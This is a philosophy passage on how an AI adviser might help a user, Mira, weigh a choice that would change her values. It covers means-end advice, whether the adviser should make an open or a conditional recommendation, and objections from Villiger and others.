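Duties to other people are harder to fit into advice about means. If Mira has promised to care for a sick friend who is relying on her, the adviser can remind her of the promise. If she cares about keeping promises, the reminder helps her pursue one of her own ends. If she doesn't, an adviser that follows Hume has nothing more to say once she has the facts right. Telling her that she ought to keep the promise anyway would go beyond advice about means. That seems acceptable when someone else could be badly hurt, but the developers should then admit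 that they have given the adviser an end of its own.

### Whether the adviser should recommend an option

Mira may still ask the adviser what she should do. One reason to answer is that refusing isn't neutral. People tend to stick with what they have, so an adviser that offers no opinion may favour declining. The way it presents the facts will also influence her. Pettigrew cites experiments in which people tended to prefer whichever of two options they came across first. An open recommendation, with reasons, at least gives her something to disagree with. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences. A good friend who knew the facts would probably give Mira an opinion if she asked for one.

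But a friend advises only a few people, and different friends would weigh Mira's present and later selves differently. A popular AI adviser with *w* fixed at 0.4 would tell everyone in her position to accept. Those who accepted would be glad they had, so complaints would be unlikely to reveal a problem with the weight. If the developers changed *w* to 0.6, the adviser would tell everyone in her position to decline, and those who declined would be glad too. User satisfaction therefore can't show the developers which weight to use.

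Another of Villiger's objections concerns options that are on a par. Someone choosing between becoming a doctor or a philosopher could ask a chatbot which is better for her and commit to its answer. He argues that she would then have no reason of her own for the choice. The chatbot's answer could still help if she found a consideration in it that she wanted to live by, such as taking responsibility for other people's well-being. Villiger also warns that a system that learns from behaviour can't easily distinguish a commitment from an ordinary preference. It might tell her that one career is better for her when the choice is hers to make.

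These objections are much weaker against a conditional recommendation. The adviser could tell Mira to decline if she wants to go by what she values now, and to accept only if she would give the person she would become more than half the weight. If she says she would, the recommendation to accept follows from an end she has set herself.

If she doesn't know, the adviser can ask whether she sees the enhanced values as an improvement and which of her present concerns she is willing to lose. It shouldn't choose a weight for her. If the offer has no deadline, the adviser can reasonably suggest that she wait until she has a clearer view, as long as it points out that waiting means living by her present preferences.
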